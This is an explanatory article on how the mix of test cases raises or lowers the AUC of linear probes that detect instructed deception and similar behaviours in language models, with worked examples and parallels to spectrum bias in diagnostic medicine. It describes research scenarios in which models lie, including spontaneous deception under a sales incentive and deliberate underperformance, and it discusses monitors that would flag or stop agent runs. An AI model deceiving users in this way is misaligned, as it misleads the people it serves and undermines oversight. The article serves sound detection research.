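# How the mix of test cases raises or lowers the AUC of probes for instructed behaviours

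## Probes for instructed behaviours and what AUC measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a neural network's internal state to predict some property of the text the network is processing or writing. AI safety researchers build probes for language models to try to detect behaviour that the text alone may not reveal, such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. Much of this work concerns instructed behaviours, which the model is told to produce in the prompt. An experimenter tells the model to lie, underperform or answer in a certain format, then measures how well the probe separates those cases from others. The usual metric is the AUC, which measures, from 0 to 1, how well the probe's scores rank cases with the behaviour above cases without it.

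The same probe can get very different AUCs on different sets of test cases. Medical researchers have studied this problem in diagnostic tests since the 1970s.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model will succeed at a task before it writes anything, writes the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ as $h_i^{\ell} \in \mathbb{R}^D$, where $D$ is the length of the vector. These activations come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

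A linear probe turns an activation into a single score by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe's only parameters are the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, which some probes omit. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers often find the weights with logistic regression, which converts $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and searches for the weights that make the correct training labels most probable. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction a case's activations lie.

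Probing owes a lot to neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the analysis of brain scans, where each measured value averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, but a researcher with a language model's weights can record every artificial neuron exactly. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues collected activations while models processed true and false statements, then trained a linear classifier to predict which statements were true. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers gave the best predictions.

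A probe that predicts well shows that the labels correlate with some direction in the activations, but not what else correlates with that direction. If all the lies in the training data are about history and all the true statements are about chemistry, a probe for topic would do just as well as a probe for lying. The standard remedy is to use contrast pairs, which are two inputs written to differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues made from a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", by subtracting one activation from the other.

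### The instruction-pair method

For deception, the contrast often lies between two system prompts (a system prompt is the text a developer places ahead of the conversation to set the model's role). Zou and colleagues introduced this design, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned it into a supervised deception detector in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on that version. Their procedure for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, runs as follows:

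1. Take a short factual statement, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The main training set has about 200 such statements, some true and some false.
2. Place the statement after each of two system prompts. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing the same.
3. Force the statement as the model's reply. The experimenter inserts it where the model's answer would go, and the model processes it as though it had written it.
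4. Record the activations at layer 20 for every token of the reply except the last five, average them over tokens, and rescale them to zero mean and unit variance.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two system prompts stood above the statement.

Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens to cut the reply off before it states the fact, at "The blue whale is the", so that the probe can't rely on whether the sentence is true. Truth alone couldn't predict the label anyway, since every statement appears under both prompts. But the ending could reveal whether the sentence fits the instruction, because a true ending after a prompt to deceive is a mismatch, and the activations might well reflect it. Without the ending, the probe can use only the system prompt's effect on how the model processes half a neutral sentence.

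Natarajan and colleagues interpret that remainder as deceptive intent. They may be right, but the training data don't establish this. The two classes differ in their system prompts, so the classifier could separate them equally well using any lasting trace of the prompt, including traces that have more to do with playing a character or with the word "deceptive" than with planning to mislead anybody. Testing the interpretation requires applying the probe to other cases, so their test sets contain replies that the model wrote itself, in scenarios such as pressure to lie or a fictional setting with an incentive.

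### The ROC curve and AUC

A probe used as an alarm flags every case that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under this curve.

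The area can also be read as a probability, which is easier to work with. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) showed that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, it's the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative, 0 means the reverse, and random scores would give about 0.5.

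Suppose a probe gives three positive cases the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative cases the scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs:

| | Negative, 0.6 | Negative, 0.4 | Negative, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. The area under the curve is the same. As the threshold falls, the true positive rate climbs to 2/3 before the probe flags any negative. The negative at 0.6 then moves the curve right to a false positive rate of 1/3, the tie at 0.4 moves it diagonally to (2/3, 1), and the last negative moves it to (1, 1). The area under these three segments is 4/18 + 5/18 + 6/18 = 15/18. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten or converting them to probabilities doesn't change the AUC.

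### The ratio of cases and the choice of cases

Replacing each negative case with ten copies gives 3 positives and 30 negatives. There are now 90 pairs, the entries add up to 75, and the AUC is still 0.83. This holds in general because, as Williams (2020) points out in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, the true positive rate is calculated only from the positives and the false positive rate only from the negatives. The ROC curve therefore doesn't depend on how many there are of each, apart from sampling noise, which is considerable in small test sets.

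Other measures do depend on it. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and with $r$ for the ratio of positives to negatives, Williams writes it as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \frac{1}{r}\,\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. With a threshold of 0.6, the original six cases have a precision of 2/3: two of the three flagged cases are positive. With ten times as many negatives it drops to 2/12. People who evaluate rare behaviours therefore have a good reason to like AUC, since a balanced test set gives the same answer as one where the behaviour is rare, provided the cases within each class are of the same kinds in the same proportions.

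Changing the test cases can change the AUC even when the probe and the one-to-one ratio of positives to negatives stay the same. In the earlier example with three positives and three negatives, replacing the negative at 0.6 with an easier one at 0.2 raises the AUC to 8.5/9, or 0.94. Replacing only the negative at 0.1 with a harder one at 0.8 lowers it to 5.5/9, or 0.61. Replacing only the positive at 0.4 with a more blatant case at 0.8 raises it to exactly 1. In practice, the easy negative could be a request for a recipe and the hard one a short story with a lying character.

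Machine-learning researchers debated a version of this problem twenty years ago. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against using ROC analysis to predict a classifier's performance under a new class distribution when the classes contain causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates. Fawcett and Peter Flach replied in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that this concern applies mainly to one of two general types of domain, and that there are real domains of the other type where ROC analysis should remain valid. Both positions are compatible with the arithmetic above, but the warning seems to apply to deception probes. "Deceptive" covers role-play, concealment under pressure and deliberate underperformance, "honest" covers more or less everything else, and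 there's no reason to expect the mix within either class to stay the same between a test set and real use.

### Three labels

So far "positive" has meant a case with the behaviour, as if that were a single thing. In experiments on instructed behaviours it can mean that the instruction was present, that the model obeyed it, or that the behaviour occurred without any instruction. Four simple cases show how these labels come apart:

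| Case | Instruction to lie present | Instruction obeyed | Lie without an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt says to lie about the capital of France; the model answers "Lyon" | yes | yes | no |
| The prompt says to lie about the capital of France; the model answers "Paris" | yes | no | no |
| The prompt offers a reward for a sale; the model denies a known defect | no | does not apply | yes |
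| The prompt offers a reward for a sale; the model admits the defect | no | does not apply | no |

The presence of an instruction is the easiest label to get, because the experimenter wrote the prompt and needn't look at the reply. It is also the only label that a contrast pair of system prompts supplies. In the instruction-pair method, the experimenter fixes the reply in advance, so the model can't obey or disobey. Even a true sentence about whales counts as a positive training example if it follows the deceptive prompt (second row of the table).

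To label whether a model obeyed an instruction, researchers have to check what it did. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message (for example, to answer in JSON, a structured data format, and to answer in plain prose), and used a program to determine which one the reply followed. Both instructions appear in every test case, so their presence alone can't reveal the label. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe predicted which instruction the model would follow, before it began its reply, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 (the average of the accuracy on each class, where 0.5 is chance). But a classifier with no access to activations reached 0.80 using only the pair of instructions, their wording and which one was in the system prompt, so a good part of the probe's apparent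 success could have come from the mix of test cases.

When a behaviour isn't instructed, someone or something has to judge the reply to label it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, built an instructed and a spontaneous dataset for Llama-3.1-70B. In both, the system prompt contained a scenario and a fact. In the instructed set, it also told the model to be honest or deceptive, and Luikham used that instruction as the label. In the spontaneous set, the scenario contained only an incentive to deceive, and a second language model labelled each reply. A probe trained on spontaneous cases reached an AUC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, against 0.981 on the tokens of the reply. In instructed cases, by contrast, the prompt already contains the instruction that sets the label.

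A model that follows an instruction to lie may still not be lying, if lying means asserting what one believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that some prompts, especially role-play prompts, may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This shows that the model knows the answer under that prompt, but it can't rule out that the model's belief changes once the role-play starts.

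Confusing these labels can greatly change a probe's AUC. von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions truthfully under a default assistant prompt and falsely under personas such as a conspiracy theorist, so the system prompt alone was enough to predict the label. On these cases, an instruction-pair probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.862. When they put the same answers, both true and false, under the persona prompt, the same probe's AUC fell to 0.438, which is worse than chance. A probe whose training pairs shared a system prompt and differed only in the reply fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. The missing prompt cue may not fully explain the instruction-pair probe's drop, because under the persona prompt the true answer is also less likely and out of character.

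AUC varies just as widely across ordinary test sets. The baseline probe of Natarajan and colleagues scored 0.984 on one deception dataset and 0.374 on another, with the same weights and the same language model. If they had published only the first score, it would have looked like a property of the probe. A single AUC doesn't show how much of the score is due to the probe and the model, and how much to the test cases.

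## How the mix of cases changes the AUC of a fixed probe

A probe's weights are fixed after training, so it gives each case the same score every time. A new test set can therefore change the AUC only by changing which positives are compared with which negatives. Anyone who has sorted the cases into types and measured the AUC for each pairing of types can easily calculate the effect of case mix.

### A weighted average over pairs of types

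Suppose a share $p_i$ of the positives belongs to type $i$, and a share $q_j$ of the negatives to type $j$. For a deception probe, the positive types could be role-play and sales pressure, and the negative types recipes and short stories with a lying character. Draw one positive and one negative at random. The chance that they come from types $i$ and $j$ is $p_i q_j$. Given that they do, the chance that the positive scores higher, with ties counting half, is the AUC between those two types, $A_{ij}$. Adding up all the pairings gives

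$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, A_{ij}$$

This identity assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, and it holds exactly in a finite test set, where $p_i q_j$ is the share of positive-negative pairs that combine type $i$ with type $j$. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) states it for groups of people. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) proves it by splitting up the sum over pairs, and illustrates it with six cases in two clusters. The first cluster has positives at 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative at 0.4. The second has a positive at 0.6 and negatives at 0.7 and 0.3. The AUC is 0.5 within the second cluster, which supplies two of the nine pairs, and 1 for every other pairing. The overall AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, even though the score is no better than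 chance in the second cluster.

Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.99 against easy negatives and 0.65 against hard ones, with the same positives in both cases. If a share $h$ of the negatives is hard, the AUC is $0.99(1-h) + 0.65h$, or $0.99 - 0.34h$. The table also shows a second probe, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 against the same two types.

| Hard negatives, share of all negatives | AUC of the first probe | AUC of the second probe |
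| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.956 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.684 | 0.81 |

The two probes have the same AUC at 37.5% hard negatives. The first scores higher below that share and the second above it, so a benchmark's designers can unintentionally decide which probe ranks first when they choose how many hard negatives to include.

Real test sets usually differ in their positives as well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports on probes for unsafe prompts in four language models. Their AUCs were 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, the prompt collection that supplied the training data, and 0.669 to 0.840 on a second collection, OR-Bench. Hard negatives are a likely cause of the drop, since OR-Bench includes benign prompts that sound harmful, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these at their default threshold. The positives were also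 harder. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. To measure how much of the drop comes from each, one would also score each collection's positives against the other's negatives, which would give all four values of $A_{ij}$.

The AUC can differ a lot between those crossed pairings even when the probe does about equally well within each group. Kallus and Zhou trained a risk score on data about reoffending, with people who hadn't reoffended within two years as the positives and violent reoffenders as the negatives. The AUCs within each group were fairly similar, at 0.737 among Black people and 0.701 among white people. But the AUC was 0.604 for Black non-reoffenders against white reoffenders, and 0.813 for white non-reoffenders against Black reoffenders.

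### Pooled and within-item AUC

Many test sets contain the same item several times, such as one question under an honest and a deceptive prompt, or one task that a model attempts ten times. The pooled AUC uses every positive-negative pair. The within-item AUC uses only pairs that share an item. If item $u$ has $P_u$ positives, $N_u$ negatives and an AUC of $A_u$ between them, then

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_u P_u N_u A_u}{\sum_u P_u N_u}$$

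Items with only positives or only negatives drop out. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, relate the two measures through $w$, the share of all positive-negative pairs that come from the same item. Their relation can be written as

$$A_{\text{pool}} = A_{\text{cross}} + w\,\left(A_{\text{within}} - A_{\text{cross}}\right)$$

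where $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC over pairs from different items. With $K$ items that all have the same numbers of positives and negatives, $w$ is $1/K$. In a test set of 500 such items, raising the within-item AUC from chance to perfect adds 0.001 to the pooled AUC if the comparisons between items stay the same.

Pooling topics can give a high AUC to a score that doesn't separate positives from negatives within any topic. Suppose 80% of positives and 20% of negatives are about history, the rest are about chemistry, and the score depends only on the topic, with history scoring higher. Within each topic, every positive ties with every negative, so the AUC is 0.5. In the pooled set, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs have a history positive and a chemistry negative, so the positive scores higher. Another 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% have a chemistry positive and a history negative, so the negative scores higher.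 The other 32% are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

The mix of topics can also give a mediocre pooled AUC to a score that separates the classes perfectly within each topic. Suppose the two topics are equally common in both classes, and every positive outscores every negative on its own topic. If every chemistry negative also outscores every history positive, the score misorders those pairs, which are a quarter of the total, and the pooled AUC is 0.75. On the lopsided test set from the previous paragraph, those pairs are 64% of the total, so the same score would have a pooled AUC of 0.36, against 0.80 for the score based only on topic. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives this kind of reversal, a relative of Simpson's paradox, as a reason not to use pooled AUC as a headline figure on mixed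 data.

Medical statisticians know that pooling groups can make a ROC curve too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) simulates a disease marker at two study centres. The marker separated sick from healthy people equally well at both, but healthy people at one centre tended to have higher values. The pooled ROC curve overstated this separation when 83% of people at that centre and 36% at the other were sick, and understated it when half were sick at each.

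The largest measured gaps between pooled and within-item AUC come from attempts to predict whether a language model will fail at a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which a model attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has a pooled AUC of 0.900 and a within-task AUC of exactly 0.500. On 80,036 recorded runs, where an item was a combination of task and model, a similar predictor that never saw the run it was scoring had a pooled AUC of 0.945 and a within-item AUC of 0.500. A predictor that used the first five turns of the run had a pooled AUC of 0.686 but a within-item AUC of only 0.543. In the collections where Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report the weight $w$, pairs from the same item made up at most 0.07% of all pairs.

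Probes on activations show the same pattern. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning whether it will solve a mathematics problem. The probe's pooled AUC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The two figures come from different subsets of the data, so the gap between them isn't a clean measurement, but 0.496 is about chance, which suggests that the probe doesn't detect how the attempt is going. Bulut also trained a probe after removing each problem's average activation, and it did slightly better, with 0.556 at 32 tokens. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a smaller gap when using a model's token-by-token certainty to predict whether its answer is correct: the AUC was 0.583 for answers to the same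 question, 0.801 for answers to different questions and 0.799 pooled.

The within-item AUC isn't always lower than the AUC across items. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a correctness probe had an AUC of 0.683 across questions and 0.740 within them. The within-question AUC comes from 73 pairs, with an interval from 0.636 to 0.831. A simple classifier that used only the words of the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of those pairs correctly. Holding the question constant removes differences between questions but leaves every other cue, including word choice, in place.

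Instruction contrast pairs are less prone to inflated AUC than these data sets, because every item appears once in each class. A score that depends only on the item therefore has the same distribution among positives and negatives, so its pooled AUC is 0.5. Pooling can still lower the AUC of a good probe. It can also inflate AUC if the label is whether the model obeyed, because models obey some instructions much more often than others. This may partly explain why the activation-free classifier of Balp-Straffon and colleagues did so well.

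The within-item AUC is not necessarily the right one to report. Janes and colleagues point out that nobody in a clinic has to decide which of two patients is the sick one. In *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, Janes and Pepe describe their adjusted ROC curve as a weighted average of the curves for each stratum. It corresponds to setting a separate threshold in each stratum. A monitor with one threshold for all traffic can't do this, so if chemistry questions raise its scores, the resulting false alarms are real. However, someone deciding whether to stop a particular run needs to know how it compares with other runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated by simulation that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile at a within-task AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, well above the 0.50 to 0.55 of the early monitors they tested.

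### The binormal formula

So far the $A_{ij}$ have been numbers to measure. A simple model of the scores predicts them. Suppose that positive and negative scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their means differ by $s\sigma$. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then normal too, with mean $s\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

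$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Statisticians call this the binormal model. A separation $s$ of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92, 3 gives 0.98 and 4 gives 0.998, so near the ceiling the AUC hardly responds to $s$.

For a probe, $s$ is the separation along the probe's direction. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) also gives the largest $s$ that any direction can reach. If the activations of both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and their means differ by the vector $\Delta$, the maximum is the Mahalanobis distance, $s = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$. The weights $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ reach this maximum, and under these assumptions no nonlinear classifier can do better.

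In the earlier example, AUCs of 0.99 and 0.65 correspond to separations of about 3.3 and 0.5. The half-and-half mixture has an AUC of 0.82, which would convert to a separation of 1.3, far from the actual separation for either type of negative. A mixture of two normal distributions with different means isn't normal, so the formula has to be applied to each pairing of positives and negatives before taking the weighted average of the AUCs.

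In this model, pooling can also lower the AUC of a probe on contrast pairs. Suppose a deceptive prompt raises every item's score by 2, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing two scores for the same item cancels the item's baseline, and the within-item AUC is 0.92. If baselines vary across items with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between scores from different items has a variance of 10, compared with 2 for scores from the same item. The AUC for pairs from different items is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{10})$, about 0.74, and with many items the pooled AUC is nearly the same.

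### When only some cases carry a signal

Hai and Li study a more drastic kind of mixing. Their probes predict which demographic group a text refers to, and only a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts, which they call the purity, contains a marker such as "man" or "woman". The rest are neutral and carry no information about their label. In their model, the two marked groups lie a distance $s$ apart and the neutral texts lie halfway between them. Each class then has two types of case, and the weighted average has four terms:

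| Positive | Negative | Share of pairs | AUC of the pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| marked | marked | $\alpha^2$ | $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$ |
| marked | neutral | $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | $\Phi(s/2\sqrt{2})$ |
| neutral | marked | $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | $\Phi(s/2\sqrt{2})$ |
| neutral | neutral | $(1-\alpha)^2$ | $1/2$ |

Their sum is the purity law:

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

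As $s$ grows, every pairing with at least one marked case approaches an AUC of 1. Such pairs make up $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the total. The remaining $(1-\alpha)^2$ are coin tosses, and the limit is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2} = 1-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$ this is $1 - 0.49/2 = 0.755$. A better probe cannot raise it further, because the neutral cases contain no signal to detect. With a separation of 2, the AUC at the same purity would be about 0.65.

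Hai and Li tested the law on six open-weight models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) with markers of gender, race, religion and age, 24 combinations in all. For each kind of marker, they wrote 680 marked sentences from 340 templates, and 680 neutral sentences that used words like "person" in the same templates. They gave the neutral sentences random labels. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from the middle layer, averaged over tokens.

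With marked sentences only, all 24 probes had an AUC of 1.000, although the estimated separations ran from 8.3 to 39.8. With 300 sentences at a purity of 0.3, the AUCs fell to between 0.671 and 0.729, a little below the predicted 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the small training sample, which is reasonable, since the law gives the highest AUC any probe could reach. They then predicted the AUC at nine purities from the separation they had measured at $\alpha = 1$. The mean absolute error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst. More flexible classifiers did worse than the linear probe. The median AUC was 0.068 lower for a kernel method and 0.015 lower for a small neural network.

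This is good evidence for the mixture arithmetic but rather weak evidence for the part of the law that involves $s$. At separations above 8, the predicted curve is practically the limit $1-(1-\alpha)^2/2$, which can be drawn without measuring $s$. The dependence on $s$ was tested mainly on synthetic data, where Hai and Li knew the true separation and the formula was off by less than 0.006 across 35 settings. Their paraphrased sentences add one informative point from a real model. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the separation fell to 2.8, where the formula predicts an AUC of 0.977 and the probe's measured AUC was 0.984. Hai and Li also retrained the probe at each purity, so the training mix changed along with the test mix. In the theory this makes no difference, because the best direction is the same at every purity.

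Hai and Li also tried to predict a probe's AUC without labels, using an index of how far the variance of the activations concentrates in a single direction. They reasoned that a strong signal would dominate the variance. The index predicted AUC poorly. Its rank correlation with the actual AUC ranged from −0.34 to 0.36 at a given purity, and was 0.09 over all purities together. Hai and Li attribute this to the largest directions of variance in real models, which they say mostly have nothing to do with the marker. Feeding the index through the purity law raised the overall correlation to 0.88, but that calculation takes $\alpha$ as an input, and $\alpha$ alone accounts for most of the variation in AUC. The separation they estimated from labelled pairs predicted AUC much better than the index did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 at a purity of 0.3.

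The law applies to instructions only if two opposite instructions, such as to be honest and to deceive, replace "man" and "woman", with the same share of marked cases in each class. The uninstructed cases also need labels unrelated to their activations, which Hai and Li ensured by randomising. If an experimenter instead labels each prompt by whether it contains an instruction to deceive, all the uninstructed prompts become negatives, every positive carries the signal, and for large $s$ the AUC approaches 1 at any purity.

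The uninstructed cases would also have to score midway between the two instructions. That seems doubtful for honesty, since a model without instructions mostly answers honestly and its activations may resemble those under the honest prompt. Hai and Li give a version of the law for uninstructed cases that don't score midway. If these cases coincide with the honest ones, the probe can't distinguish a positive without a signal from any negative, and the AUC's limit for large $s$ drops to $(1+\alpha)/2$, or 0.65 at $\alpha = 0.3$.

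Neutral cases must also be free of cues that shift the probe's scores. When Hai and Li applied their gender probes to 160 supposedly neutral sentences about professions, the scores predicted whether the profession was stereotypically male or female with AUCs of 0.688 to 0.873. When they made the neutral labels agree with the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC at low purity levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. A prompt about selling a used car could similarly suggest deception without containing an instruction to deceive.

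The law seems most useful where the label is the model's behaviour and only some of the activations contain a trace of it. Even there, one can't work out the purity from a single AUC. The 0.604 that Luikham measured for spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt would fit either a very strong signal in 11% of cases or a faint one, with a separation of 0.37, in all of them. A developer would want to know which, because the probe could detect a few cases with near certainty if the signal were strong, but none reliably if it were faint.

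### What makes a case difficult

So far, "hard negative" has meant a negative case that the probe tends to rank too high. More exactly, for a given probe and set of positives, the difficulty of a negative is the share of those positives that score below it, with ties counting half. The difficulty of a positive is the share of negatives that score above it, with ties again counting half. The AUC is one minus the average difficulty of either the negatives or the positives, because both averages count the same misranked pairs. Janes and colleagues use one minus the difficulty of a positive when they calculate the AUC as the average percentile of sick patients' values among those of healthy patients.

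In the earlier example with positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the negative at 0.6 scores higher than one of the three positives, so its difficulty is 1/3. The negative at 0.4 ties with one positive, so its difficulty is 1/6. The negative at 0.1 scores below all three, so its difficulty is 0. The average difficulty is 1/6, and the AUC is 5/6. A case's difficulty depends on the probe and the comparison set as well as the case itself, and changing only the layer the probe reads can change it. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a study of probes for harmful prompts, found that probes separated easy negatives best in early-to-middle layers and hard negatives best in substantially later ones.

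Difficulty can also be measured without the probe. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used three difficulty tiers that a benchmark's designers had assigned to its tasks in advance, and the models' failure rates rose from 0.313 to 0.710 to 0.962 across the tiers. Bulut used the human difficulty level of each mathematics problem and, separately, the share of a model's other attempts that succeeded. For instructed behaviours, one could grade positives by how openly the prompt asks for the behaviour, and negatives by how much their wording resembles a positive's. These grades may not match how hard each case is for the probe. A lie that fools most readers may leave an obvious trace in the activations, and a recipe may set off the probe for no apparent reason.

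An outside grade of difficulty may be unrelated to the probe's errors, so finding a relation is informative. Selecting cases by the probe's own score guarantees a relation. For example, a probe with random scores has an AUC of 0.5. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of the negatives, as the "hard" ones, lowers the AUC to 0.25. Keeping only the lower-scoring half, perhaps because the high scorers look like labelling mistakes, raises it to 0.75. Because the scores are random, the cases in the two halves don't differ in any way that matters, and the change in AUC comes only from the selection rule.

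Outcome-based grades need some of the same caution. If each attempt's grade is the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, a successful attempt always gets a slightly lower grade than a failed one, because its own success isn't counted. Bulut notes that this makes the grade's within-problem AUC exactly 0, however little information the grade carries about the individual attempt. In a separate analysis, he selected 148 problems and partial solutions on which a model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts, then ran four more attempts on each. In 58% of them, the new attempts again produced one to three successes, so the middling success rates weren't due only to how he selected the cases.

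Running a probe again on the same text gives the same score, so repetition doesn't help. Choosing hard cases with a second probe avoids the direct circularity, but it biases any comparison of the two probes against the second. It is better to look for what a probe's mistakes have in common. If many false alarms are fiction with lying characters, the researcher can write new stories of that kind and include all of them in the test, whatever their scores. The AUC against those stories then estimates one $A_{ij}$, for a type of case that other people can recognise and count.

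## Spectrum bias in diagnostic medicine

Medical tests have often looked excellent in their first study and then failed in the clinic. One such test measured carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, recount that 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised CEA levels, while levels in healthy people were much lower. CEA therefore seemed a promising way to diagnose bowel cancer, or even to screen for it. Later studies included people with bowel cancer at an earlier stage, and compared them with people who had other cancers or other gut disorders. The test was so much less accurate in these studies that doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening.

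In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations to explain why so many tests had proved worthless after seeming promising at first. They identified two major problems. Some studies included too narrow a range of diseased and healthy people, which can make a test look better than it is at both detecting a disease and ruling it out. In others, the people who made the diagnosis and the people who interpreted the test didn't work independently.

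Later writers coined the term "spectrum bias" from Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion of the patient spectrum. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer "spectrum effect", because tests inherently perform differently in different groups of people.

### Why extreme groups make a test look better

Medical studies usually report sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate). Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that the spectrum effect arises because many diseases lie on a continuum and every test has some error. A moderate error can give a negative result to someone whose true blood sugar is just above the threshold for diabetes, but not to someone far above it. A test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people in the study are close to the threshold.

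Case-control studies tend to leave these people out. Researchers recruit people already known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that such studies therefore tend to select cases that are more clear-cut than those in ordinary practice. Healthy volunteers also lack the other illnesses that can cause false positives. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a blood marker of heart failure, can also be high in people with kidney failure. Jaeschke and colleagues remark that "almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected". In the weighted average of AUCs over pairs of types, a case-control study puts most of the weight on the easiest pairs.

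Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, demonstrated the effect by removing the borderline cases from a study. They had blood samples from 856 residents of a German county, weighted to represent a larger random sample of 4,185. Their reference standard was a laboratory assay of how well each sample blocked the virus from infecting cells. They counted values of 20 or more as positive. They removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100, leaving 615 clear-cut ones.

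| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut only | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear-cut only | AUC, all samples | AUC, clear-cut only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 0.985 | 0.998 |
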